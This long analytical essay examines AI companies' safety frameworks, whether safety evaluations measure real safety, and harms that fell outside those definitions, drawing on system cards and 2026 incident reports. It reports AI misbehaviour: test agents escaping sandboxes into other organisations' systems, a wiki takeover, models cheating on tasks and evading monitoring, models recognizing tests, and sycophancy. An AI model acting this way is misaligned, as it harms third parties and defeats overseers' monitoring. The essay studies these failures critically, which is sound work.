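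The institute, which chooses what the experts grade, has campaigned for limits on AI development. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These positions don't make the grades wrong, but a reader who thinks the dangers from such systems are remote would weight the six areas differently.

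A grade also can't show whether a promise has shrunk, because the institute has changed its indicators between editions. A company's grade could fall even if its policy stayed the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a better starting point. It scores twelve frameworks on the same 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and other industries, and publishes the reasoning and quotations behind every score. It appeared in December, two months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. If the same people scored the new version on the same criteria, they could show which of Anthropic's 65 scores had fallen.

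### Revision as learning

Companies reply that they revise their policies because they have learned more. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and OpenAI used the same phrase for its first framework. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly what to test for, and a company that never changed its policy would now be following a bad one. Thomas argues that setting precise thresholds years in advance turned out to be very hard, and that it was better to discover this from a voluntary policy than from a law.

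The reply works well for some of the changes. Anthropic found that three months was too short for good tests. OpenAI learned that it had been monitoring too little after Hugging Face was harmed. Both companies can point to something they discovered about the problem, and OpenAI's discovery led to stricter rules.

It works less well for the pause. Anthropic found that its competitors and the US government would not follow. It does not claim to have found that its models are less dangerous than it feared, or that pausing would fail to make its own models safer. The discovery is real, but it only shows that the promise is harder to keep, and a promise is meant to hold when keeping it gets harder. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still thinks people should hold the company to account for having made it.

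The timing of the revisions also counts against the companies. If companies revised their commitments only because they had learned something, the revisions would be spread fairly evenly over time. Two of Anthropic's came within two weeks of a moment when the old wording was about to become burdensome. This may have an innocent explanation, since staff notice the flaws in a rule when they first have to apply it, but that explanation needs evidence.

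### A record that could settle it

Software can now detect edits to company policies. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside tracker, stores dated copies and reports the differences. On 11 August it recorded a change to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document on its legal duties. A link to a featured article had changed but the framework had not, and the tracker sensibly rated this "low severity". But it takes some understanding of the subject to see that the few words about insiders in Anthropic's footnote mattered more.

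Most of the disputes depend on what the companies knew and did, so even a perfect record of the texts would not settle them.

| Dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Insiders and stolen weights | the date on which Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and an audit of its security on that date |
| The abolished threshold for AI research | the date on which Anthropic decided to abolish it, and the evidence it then had about Opus 4.6 |
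| Persuasion | any test result that would delay a release under the rules that replaced OpenAI's threshold |
| GPT-4.1 | a rule for what counts as a frontier model, written before the release |
| OpenAI's preparedness team | how many people worked on these tests before and after July 2026 |

The companies could publish almost all of this without helping a thief or a terrorist. Anthropic is closest to having someone who could check what it publishes, since its policy already provides for a yearly outside review of its procedures. It would also have to ask the reviewer to look at each revision and report whether the company was meeting the old wording when it adopted the new one.

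## Whether safety evaluations measure safety

A company can run every test it promised and still learn little about safety if the tests measure something else. In July 2024, Ren and colleagues investigated their suspicion that many safety tests mostly measure general ability. If so, a company could engage in safetywashing, even unintentionally, by training a larger model and presenting its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

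### One number for ability

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They put the results on a common scale and scored each model's capability using the first principal component, the weighted sum of the twelve results that spreads the models out most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results and ranged from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for a tiny Qwen one.

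They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, where a higher score always means safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
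| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| TAP | resisting jailbreaks that another model writes | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

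Researchers had used GPQA in experiments on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so it is less out of place than it looks.

Ren and colleagues note for comparison that ordinary ability tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. Against that figure, the safety tests' highest correlations with the combined capability score look more damning than they are, because a combined score contains less noise than any single test. A fairer comparison is with how closely a typical ability test correlates with the combined score. In their data, that score explains 70.8% of the variation in the twelve ability tests, which implies a correlation of about 84%, the square root of 0.708. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that, so they behave much like extra ability tests. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, reaches only 62.1% and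 seems to measure a mixture of ability and other things.

The low figures are shakier. With 26 models, the 95% margin around a correlation of 33% runs from just below zero to about 65%.

How testers score a property can matter as much as which property they choose. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). Another model that is right 95% of the time and says it is 99% sure is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.05 (0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05). Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and the calibration error alone at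 20.1%.

Companies have sometimes presented test results as a measure of safety when the questions mainly tested ability. In BBQ, a test of stereotyping, some questions leave out which of two people did something, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. Other questions include that fact, so they test reading comprehension. Scores on the reading questions correlate positively with models' general ability (76.8%), while scores on the ambiguous ones correlate negatively (−37.3%). Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results on the reading questions as a measure of safety.

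### What the correlations prove

The study shows that a company can raise its scores on around half of these tests without doing any work on safety. The properties those tests measure may still matter to safety. If a hospital's AI assistant knows more medicine and makes fewer dosing errors, patients are safer in the ordinary sense, even if the company can't credit its safety team for the improvement.

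Ren and colleagues define AI safety as a set of research goals that are measurably separate from general progress in AI. This definition suits a funder who wants to pay for work that wouldn't happen anyway. But it would be another narrow definition if used to describe a safe product, because it leaves out every harm that a more capable model would avoid.

A low correlation doesn't show that a test measures safety either, as they point out. For example, a test that scored models by the number of vowels in their names would probably have a low correlation.

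The correlations can also change. In 2024 the more capable models flattered users more. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the standard version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the older GPT-4o (lower is better). Some of Ren's group later built MASK, the honesty test in xAI's framework. It compares a model's statements with its own beliefs, so knowing more facts shouldn't raise the score by itself.

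### Inside a system card

The main content test in the August 2025 GPT-5 card appears in later cards in much the same form. Testers send the model requests for things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. Another language model reads each reply and decides whether it breaks the relevant policy. OpenAI reports the share of replies that pass as "not_unsafe".

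A score of 0.995 means that a grading model detected no breach of OpenAI's rules in 99.5% of replies. The score doesn't measure how many users came to harm. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so a content score needs to appear beside a measure of needless refusals.

OpenAI tested its models on two sets of requests. Its recent models scored close to perfect on the older set, so the company said the scores were no longer informative and that it would stop publishing them. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, is harder and consists of multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. The o4-mini model scored 0.724 in one of its categories, threatening hate.

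Safety evaluation scores count every breach equally, however severe it is. GPT-5's standard version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, and OpenAI's researchers read the replies and judged them to be of low severity. They may well be right, but readers can't check that judgment from the score.

The grader's mistakes also matter when scores are this high. With a score of 99.5%, the true failure rate is 1% if the grader misses half of all breaches, but may be zero if it wrongly flags one good reply in 200. OpenAI checked a different grader, which looks for factual errors, and found that it agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, the company thought the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did. It gives no comparable figure alongside the content scores.

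Like Google's filters, a test for forbidden content can't detect the harm in the lending case. Discrim-Eval comes closer to detecting it because it compares a model's decisions across age, gender and race.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependency and distress were especially hard to measure, in part because they seemed to be rare. It has since added tests with simulated users in mental-health conversations and, in August 2026, its first dedicated tests for users under 18. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI scored the mental-health conversations by the share of the model's messages that followed policy. Under this method, a conversation scores 97.5% if only one of the model's forty messages breaks policy by telling the user to stop taking their medication, and 100% if every message follows policy but together they feed a delusion.

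### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. If the model handled 99.5% of these conversations as OpenAI's policy requires, it would still mishandle about 6,000 a week. Most of those would not end in a death, but the number is too large to dismiss.

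The number of conversations with a failure can be much higher if the 99.5% refers to single replies. Suppose each conversation contains 20 replies that could go wrong. If failures are independent, 9.5% of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰), or about 114,000 a week. If the failures all fall in the same few conversations, the number stays near 6,000. So a reader needs to know whether the percentage counts replies or conversations, just as an engineer who grades a valve by Safety Integrity Level has to say what counts as a demand.

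This arithmetic only works if the score comes from conversations like the ones it is applied to, and scores on OpenAI's hard set don't. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built that set around cases its existing models weren't yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

o4-mini's score of 0.724 means a failure rate of 27.6% on the test, but its failure rate across all risky conversations could be much lower. Suppose 1% of a million risky conversations are as hard as the test, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of the rest. It would fail 2,760 times on the hard conversations and 990 times on the others, or 0.375% overall. If 10% were that hard, the overall rate would be 2.85%. Without knowing the share of hard conversations, one can't use the score to estimate how many people are affected.

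A set of hard test cases is still useful for comparing models. But if developers pick the cases because an old model failed on them, the comparison favours the new model, which may fail on different cases.

OpenAI has tried a better way to estimate real failure rates. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it took conversations broadly representative of recent use of an earlier model, removed details that identified the users, and estimated how often the new model would misbehave. A rate from this kind of sample can reasonably be used to estimate total failures by multiplying it by the number of conversations. The method's weakness is that the users were responding to the old model. If the new one is warmer, they might have confided more in it or talked to it for longer.

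### The model and the product

GPT-5 was several models under one name. A router sent each question to either the standard version or the slower "thinking" version, and people who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of each. When OpenAI tested known jailbreaks that ask for help with non-violent crime, the thinking version scored 0.995 and the standard version 0.934, which are failure rates of 0.5% and 6.6%. A user's chance of getting a forbidden answer could therefore vary thirteenfold depending on which version the router chose. Testing only one version would not have measured the failure rate of the whole product.

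Filters around a model can matter even more. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several set-ups of the same OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. The model refused throughout when all the safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused when the separate filters were off.

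That version was arguably safe as a finished product, but only because of its filters. The model would have been much more dangerous if a filter failed or someone stole its weights. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the task even without the filters. The test evidently measured something worth knowing, and it led to a change before release.

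OpenAI sometimes tests a setup closer to the finished product. It tested its GPT-Live voice models while they could hand work to other models, as they would for users. OpenAI also describes checks that run during a conversation and can interrupt a reply or play a spoken safety message.

Laboratory tests can also predict what happens in use. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's standard version was 64% less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison by the company that built the model. It also measured how often the model flattered people, not whether they were better off.

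### Models that recognize a test

A safety evaluation is weaker evidence of how a language model behaves in real use if the model can recognize the test, and models sometimes can. Joe Needham and colleagues showed this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 collections. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for their human baseline and 50% for chance.

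A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 chances to break a rule and it takes ten of them, an apparent failure rate of 1%. If it recognized 600 of these situations as tests and behaved perfectly in them, all ten failures came from the other 400, and the rate that matters in real use would be 2.5%. If it recognized every test and behaved perfectly, it would show no failures, and the testers would learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

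OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on this problem in evaluations and in training. The company looks for "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about matters such as how someone will grade or reward it. This method catches only cases where the model writes such thoughts down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to consider the results alongside the card's findings on whether the model recognizes tests.

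In the same update, OpenAI explained which tests it had written after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on situations like the ones it practised and badly on others. One test is a honeypot, a tempting chance to cheat that testers leave in the model's way, and OpenAI explained how it relates to both the training and the Hugging Face break-in in the agent case. If developers train a model to leave honeypots alone and then test it with one, a good result may show only that the model learned what it was taught.

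A model's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts some results more than others. A request for nerve-gas instructions looks suspicious whether or not it is a test, so the model has the same reason to refuse. An agent that finds an unguarded password during routine work has no such obvious signal, so its belief about who is watching could affect what it does.

### Ability as a stand-in for risk

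OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra responded more safely to hard requests from real use and from testers, and refused fewer harmless ones. Yet Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it can respond more safely to requests and still be capable of more harm. Ren and colleagues had warned more generally that a more capable model may be more truthful and also know more about weapons.

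OpenAI now wants developers to limit how capable their models are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called perplexity. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

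On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the wider case for limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on how capable AI may become relative to people, and that they must show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

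Perplexity is attractive partly because it gives one number for each model and partly because it picked up a change that matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looks at OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on text from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself improved by about 2% a year before the change and has improved by about 14% a year since.

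But perplexity barely reflected an earlier improvement in models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although almost three years separate them. Most of the progress between them came from later training. Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, thezvi adds, because their models differ in training data and in how they split text into pieces. thezvi also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A perplexity limit therefore can't show in advance whether the next model will be able to design a virus. OpenAI's ordinary tests are at least meant to measure such abilities directly, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement.

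Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the abilities a model gains from later reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

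Companies could also easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks models are more likely to pick up unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimates the size of the first drawback in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast (35% to 75%) as ability at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov doubts one can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it were true of them, capping perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. That would still be a large effect, so the drawback is a stronger objection to using perplexity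 as the only limit than to using it as one of several.

Kaplan proposes tracking three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking evasion is an improvement because the ability to evade monitoring is closer to a hazard than to general intelligence. But a model that is very good at evading monitoring could be fairly safe on an isolated computer, while a weaker one with access to a hospital's network could do serious damage.

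Neither company presents perplexity as a complete measure of safety. OpenAI's plan uses perplexity limits to determine when a developer must show that its safeguards work, but the limits don't provide a good safety evaluation for showing this. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so someone has to test the monitoring on models that may recognize the test.

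### Checking scores against harm

To find out whether a safety score measures safety, researchers would have to compare it with what happens after release. They could take the scores of 20 models, wait three months, and have reviewers read samples of real conversations without knowing which model wrote the replies. Clinicians could judge the conversations about mental health. A model with a better safety score should do less harm than an equally capable model with a worse one. If it doesn't, the safety test predicts harm no better than a test of ability does.

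Random samples of conversations would have to be large to measure rare harms. If a model does serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 contains about ten cases, too few to distinguish it reliably from a model that does such harm half as often. Reviewers could instead read a larger share of the conversations that look risky, then correct for this when estimating the overall rate of harm.

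OpenAI forecast misaligned behaviour in Astra by simulating how its own staff use the model for programming. As a first step, it could publish such forecasts before each release and the rates its monitors record afterwards. For lending, an auditor could compare a model's Discrim-Eval score with a bank's actual decisions.

Nobody should wait for an attack to find out whether a pathogen evaluation was right. Researchers can instead run trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with a model's help, but the trial Anthropic supported gave unclear results. A reassuring score on biological weapons therefore deserves less trust than one on flattery, which developers can check against millions of real conversations.

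## Whether harm has fallen outside the definitions

If narrow definitions of safety hide risk, AI products should have done harm that their developers weren't checking for. Such harm proves the claim only if a wider definition would probably have prevented it, because tests also miss things they are meant to catch. The best evidence so far comes from ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, mostly in 2025, and from the AI agents that entered other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

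### Four days of flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

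OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One rewarded the model in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them, so this probably taught the model to agree more.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran safety tests that could block it. These mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, though they also included questions about suicide and health. For potentially frontier models, the company also checked for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It tested for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, and those results did not block launches. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

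The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it that could delay a release. This resembles the gap Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe between the concept people profess and the one they act on. A test would not have been hard to find, since Ren and colleagues had scored models for sycophancy in 2024.

OpenAI also made a poor decision with the information it had. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company released it. It later called this "the wrong call". The narrow list of tests made the mistake easier to make, because the testers had no sycophancy score to set against the users' approval.

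OpenAI had some warning, as its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* also describes an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This was a reason to look further, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may chat more.

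Nine days before the update, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticized the new Preparedness Framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a company has trained further. The update was roughly such a model, but the framework's tests would not have measured flattery because they look for dangers such as help with weapons.

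OpenAI has not identified anyone the update injured. The episode is therefore good evidence of a gap in the tests, but weaker evidence that the gap caused serious harm.

### A subject the tests already covered

The most serious harm that people attribute to ChatGPT is suicide. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that the family of an American high school student has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot guided the teenager to take his own life. Even if the allegation is true, OpenAI already treated suicide as a safety issue. The company tested its models' answers about suicide before release, and in October 2025 it called its measures for suicide and self-harm "longstanding".

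OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations among the things to improve. A company can include suicide on its list of safety subjects and still know little about what its chatbot will say after hundreds of messages. That is a weakness in the testing or the product, which adding subjects to the list would not fix. OpenAI later built a set of long conversations in which it expected models to fail, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

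### Delusion, mania and emotional reliance

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models. The standard tests had not covered either. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

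These figures count people in apparent distress, not people whom ChatGPT made ill, and many would have been unwell without it. The two groups also overlap, and OpenAI warns that any method sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will flag some by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people.

Still, even a low rate of serious harm could matter in a group this large. If ChatGPT gravely worsened the condition of one in 100 of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people, while one in 100,000 would be five or six. OpenAI's figures are not enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

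The company also reported how much an October update to GPT-5 had improved its replies in the three areas. The comparison is useful because only one of them was already in the baseline tests.

| Area | In earlier baseline tests | Automated score, previous and new GPT-5 | Fall in poor replies in live use | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | yes | 77%, then 91% | 65% | 52% |
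| Psychosis, mania and similar | no | 27%, then 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | no | 50%, then 97% | about 80% | 42% |

The older model's automated scores were lowest in the areas that had not been on the list, which seems to support the claim about definitions. But OpenAI deliberately filled these tests with difficult cases, so a starting score of 27% may reflect the difficulty of the cases as much as the model's weakness. The other columns support the claim less. In live use, poor replies about psychosis and mania fell by the same proportion as poor replies about suicide. The clinicians saw the largest improvement on suicide, so the area OpenAI had already been testing evidently still needed a lot of work.

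More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, and OpenAI improved all three areas at about the same time. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from widening the list and how much from extra effort.

On 12 November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirmed that the company was using its new tests for signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance, and OpenAI released them anyway. Early measurements with real users gave it some reason to, since they showed an improvement for the Thinking model, although they suggested a decline for the Instant one. After the April episode, OpenAI had promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch,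 but the card doesn't say how bad a result on emotional reliance would have to be to do so.

### Agents that left their tests

In the conversation case, the harm comes from a released product. The agent case happened earlier, during an internal test, and Anthropic later found similar cases of its own. After OpenAI disclosed the agent case on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident by September.

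The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google had also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents were harmful even by the engineers' definition, which includes damage to property. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, classifies the Meta case as harm to property and a disruption of operations. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

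### Safeguards that began at release

Testers at OpenAI and Anthropic had left off the protections that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". Both companies believe that their release safeguards would have prevented the incidents. If they are right, the public was using a better-protected version than the companies were running internally.

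This is also convenient for the companies to believe, since it reassures customers, and it rests on their own judgement after the event. But it is an admission too. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not extend its release safeguards to all internal tests. Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, but it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those that outside partners run.

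It is less clear whether the written policies covered harm before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had described almost exactly this danger in April 2025, warning that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might bypass the "sandboxing or monitoring services" meant to contain it. (A sandbox is an isolated computer environment.) For models with High ability in cybersecurity, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A reader could reasonably take that phrase to cover agents doing the company's everyday work but not a model being tested.

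The framework also helped create the hazard, because its section on testing calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses but sets no rules for containing that version while it is being tested. Safety tests can be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during one, and under Guide 51 a test would be a stage like any other.

OpenAI was no firmer in its legal framework of May 2026, writing that its risk assessments "may" take place during development. Anthropic had removed its policy's references to cyber operations in February, two months before the earliest incident. Keeping them probably would not have helped, since the immediate fault was an internet connection that nobody knew was open.

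The agent incidents are the best evidence that a narrow definition left a hazard without adequate protection. The definition was too limited in when it applied, and the companies have since changed that. OpenAI now requires its strictest security for all cyber-related work and says that models may take unauthorized actions during development as well as after release. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its less-protected models before release to check that the model is isolated before each test and to monitor it during the test.

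### Warnings before the break-in

In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

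The framework's text favours the Midas Project, though not decisively. The words about long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. The group had complained that OpenAI was leaving out protection against a model acting on its own, which is what happened in the break-in. It did not predict the break-in itself, which involved other models and happened in a test.

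OpenAI also had an internal warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Acting on the warning did not require a wider definition of safety, because the problem was plainly a safety issue. The information did not reach the people who could stop the tests.

Anthropic blames the incidents partly on two flaws that it had already described in its system cards. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do damage to finish a narrow task. In one incident, a model decided that a real system must be part of the exercise and continued, while in another, a newer model stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

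### Mistakes, haste and surprise

Much of what went wrong in 2026 had little to do with definitions. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks so difficult that the models tried to cheat. Anthropic's first three incidents and Meta's all involved the same testing contractor, Irregular, and internet access that should have been blocked. Anthropic and Meta have different frameworks, so the shared contractor explains the similarity between their incidents better than anything the companies wrote about safety. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal rules on how developers contain their tests.

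The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 doesn't fit this explanation. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorized actions, so correct settings would not have been enough to prevent them.

Anthropic also gives evidence of haste. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%, including some that rewarded cheating. As an experiment, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems and tried to evade monitoring. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports Anthropic's suspicion that bad training contributed to the real incidents, but the company does not claim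 that bad training was the only cause.

Surprise is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI had foreseen the type of danger and misjudged only how soon a model would pose it. Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model is believable. According to Constantin, he added that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", but a company that expects this would presumably monitor its least predictable models most closely.

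### An incident by another name

A definition more directly affected what the public learned. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki about coding, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards. OpenAI learned of this but did not announce it. After Reuters reported it, the company said the "misalignment" event was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

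SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI classified the two cases differently. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, so it followed an established procedure and told the public the next day. It treated the wiki takeover as another example of misalignment, for which neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry had a reporting standard. The distinction would have meant little to the people who ran the wiki, since OpenAI's software had interfered with someone else's property in both cases.

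This supports the charge that definitions can hide risk, since people outside the company did not hear about the event. It doesn't show that OpenAI chose the category to hide it. Reuters reported that the company was already under pressure over Hugging Face, which would have been a motive for silence whatever it called the incident. OpenAI has since said that standards for sharing such incidents are overdue.

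### Harms on the list and risks off it

Some harms have happened even though the companies' definitions covered them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how attackers had used the company's models to spy on others. Anthropic had measures against this kind of misuse and a team that looked for it, but the team found and disrupted the campaign only after it had begun. The images that Grok made of real children are a worse example.

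The companies have also left out some dangers that have not led to any reported disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped tracking nuclear weapons in their main frameworks, but there is no public sign that a chatbot has helped anyone build one. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own to a list of research topics. In its first three incidents, Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of its test environment. These omissions look harmless so far, but that is only mild support for the companies, because such disasters would be rare even if the danger were real.

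In April 2025 OpenAI put two other abilities on its research list, working for long periods without human direction and undermining safeguards, because it thought the dangers were not yet well enough understood to track fully. Both featured in the Hugging Face incident 15 months later. When the framework came out, thezvi had complained that it covered only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI had named these dangers but had not yet found a good way to measure them, and how seriously a danger was treated under the framework depended on measurement.

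### The missing records

Nobody can yet say what share of the harm from AI falls outside companies' definitions, because companies choose which incidents to describe. The evaluation group METR searched public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and found 24 cases with enough detail to include. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. It is much more likely that Anthropic had published more than that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR adds that many of the descriptions have too little detail to grade with confidence.

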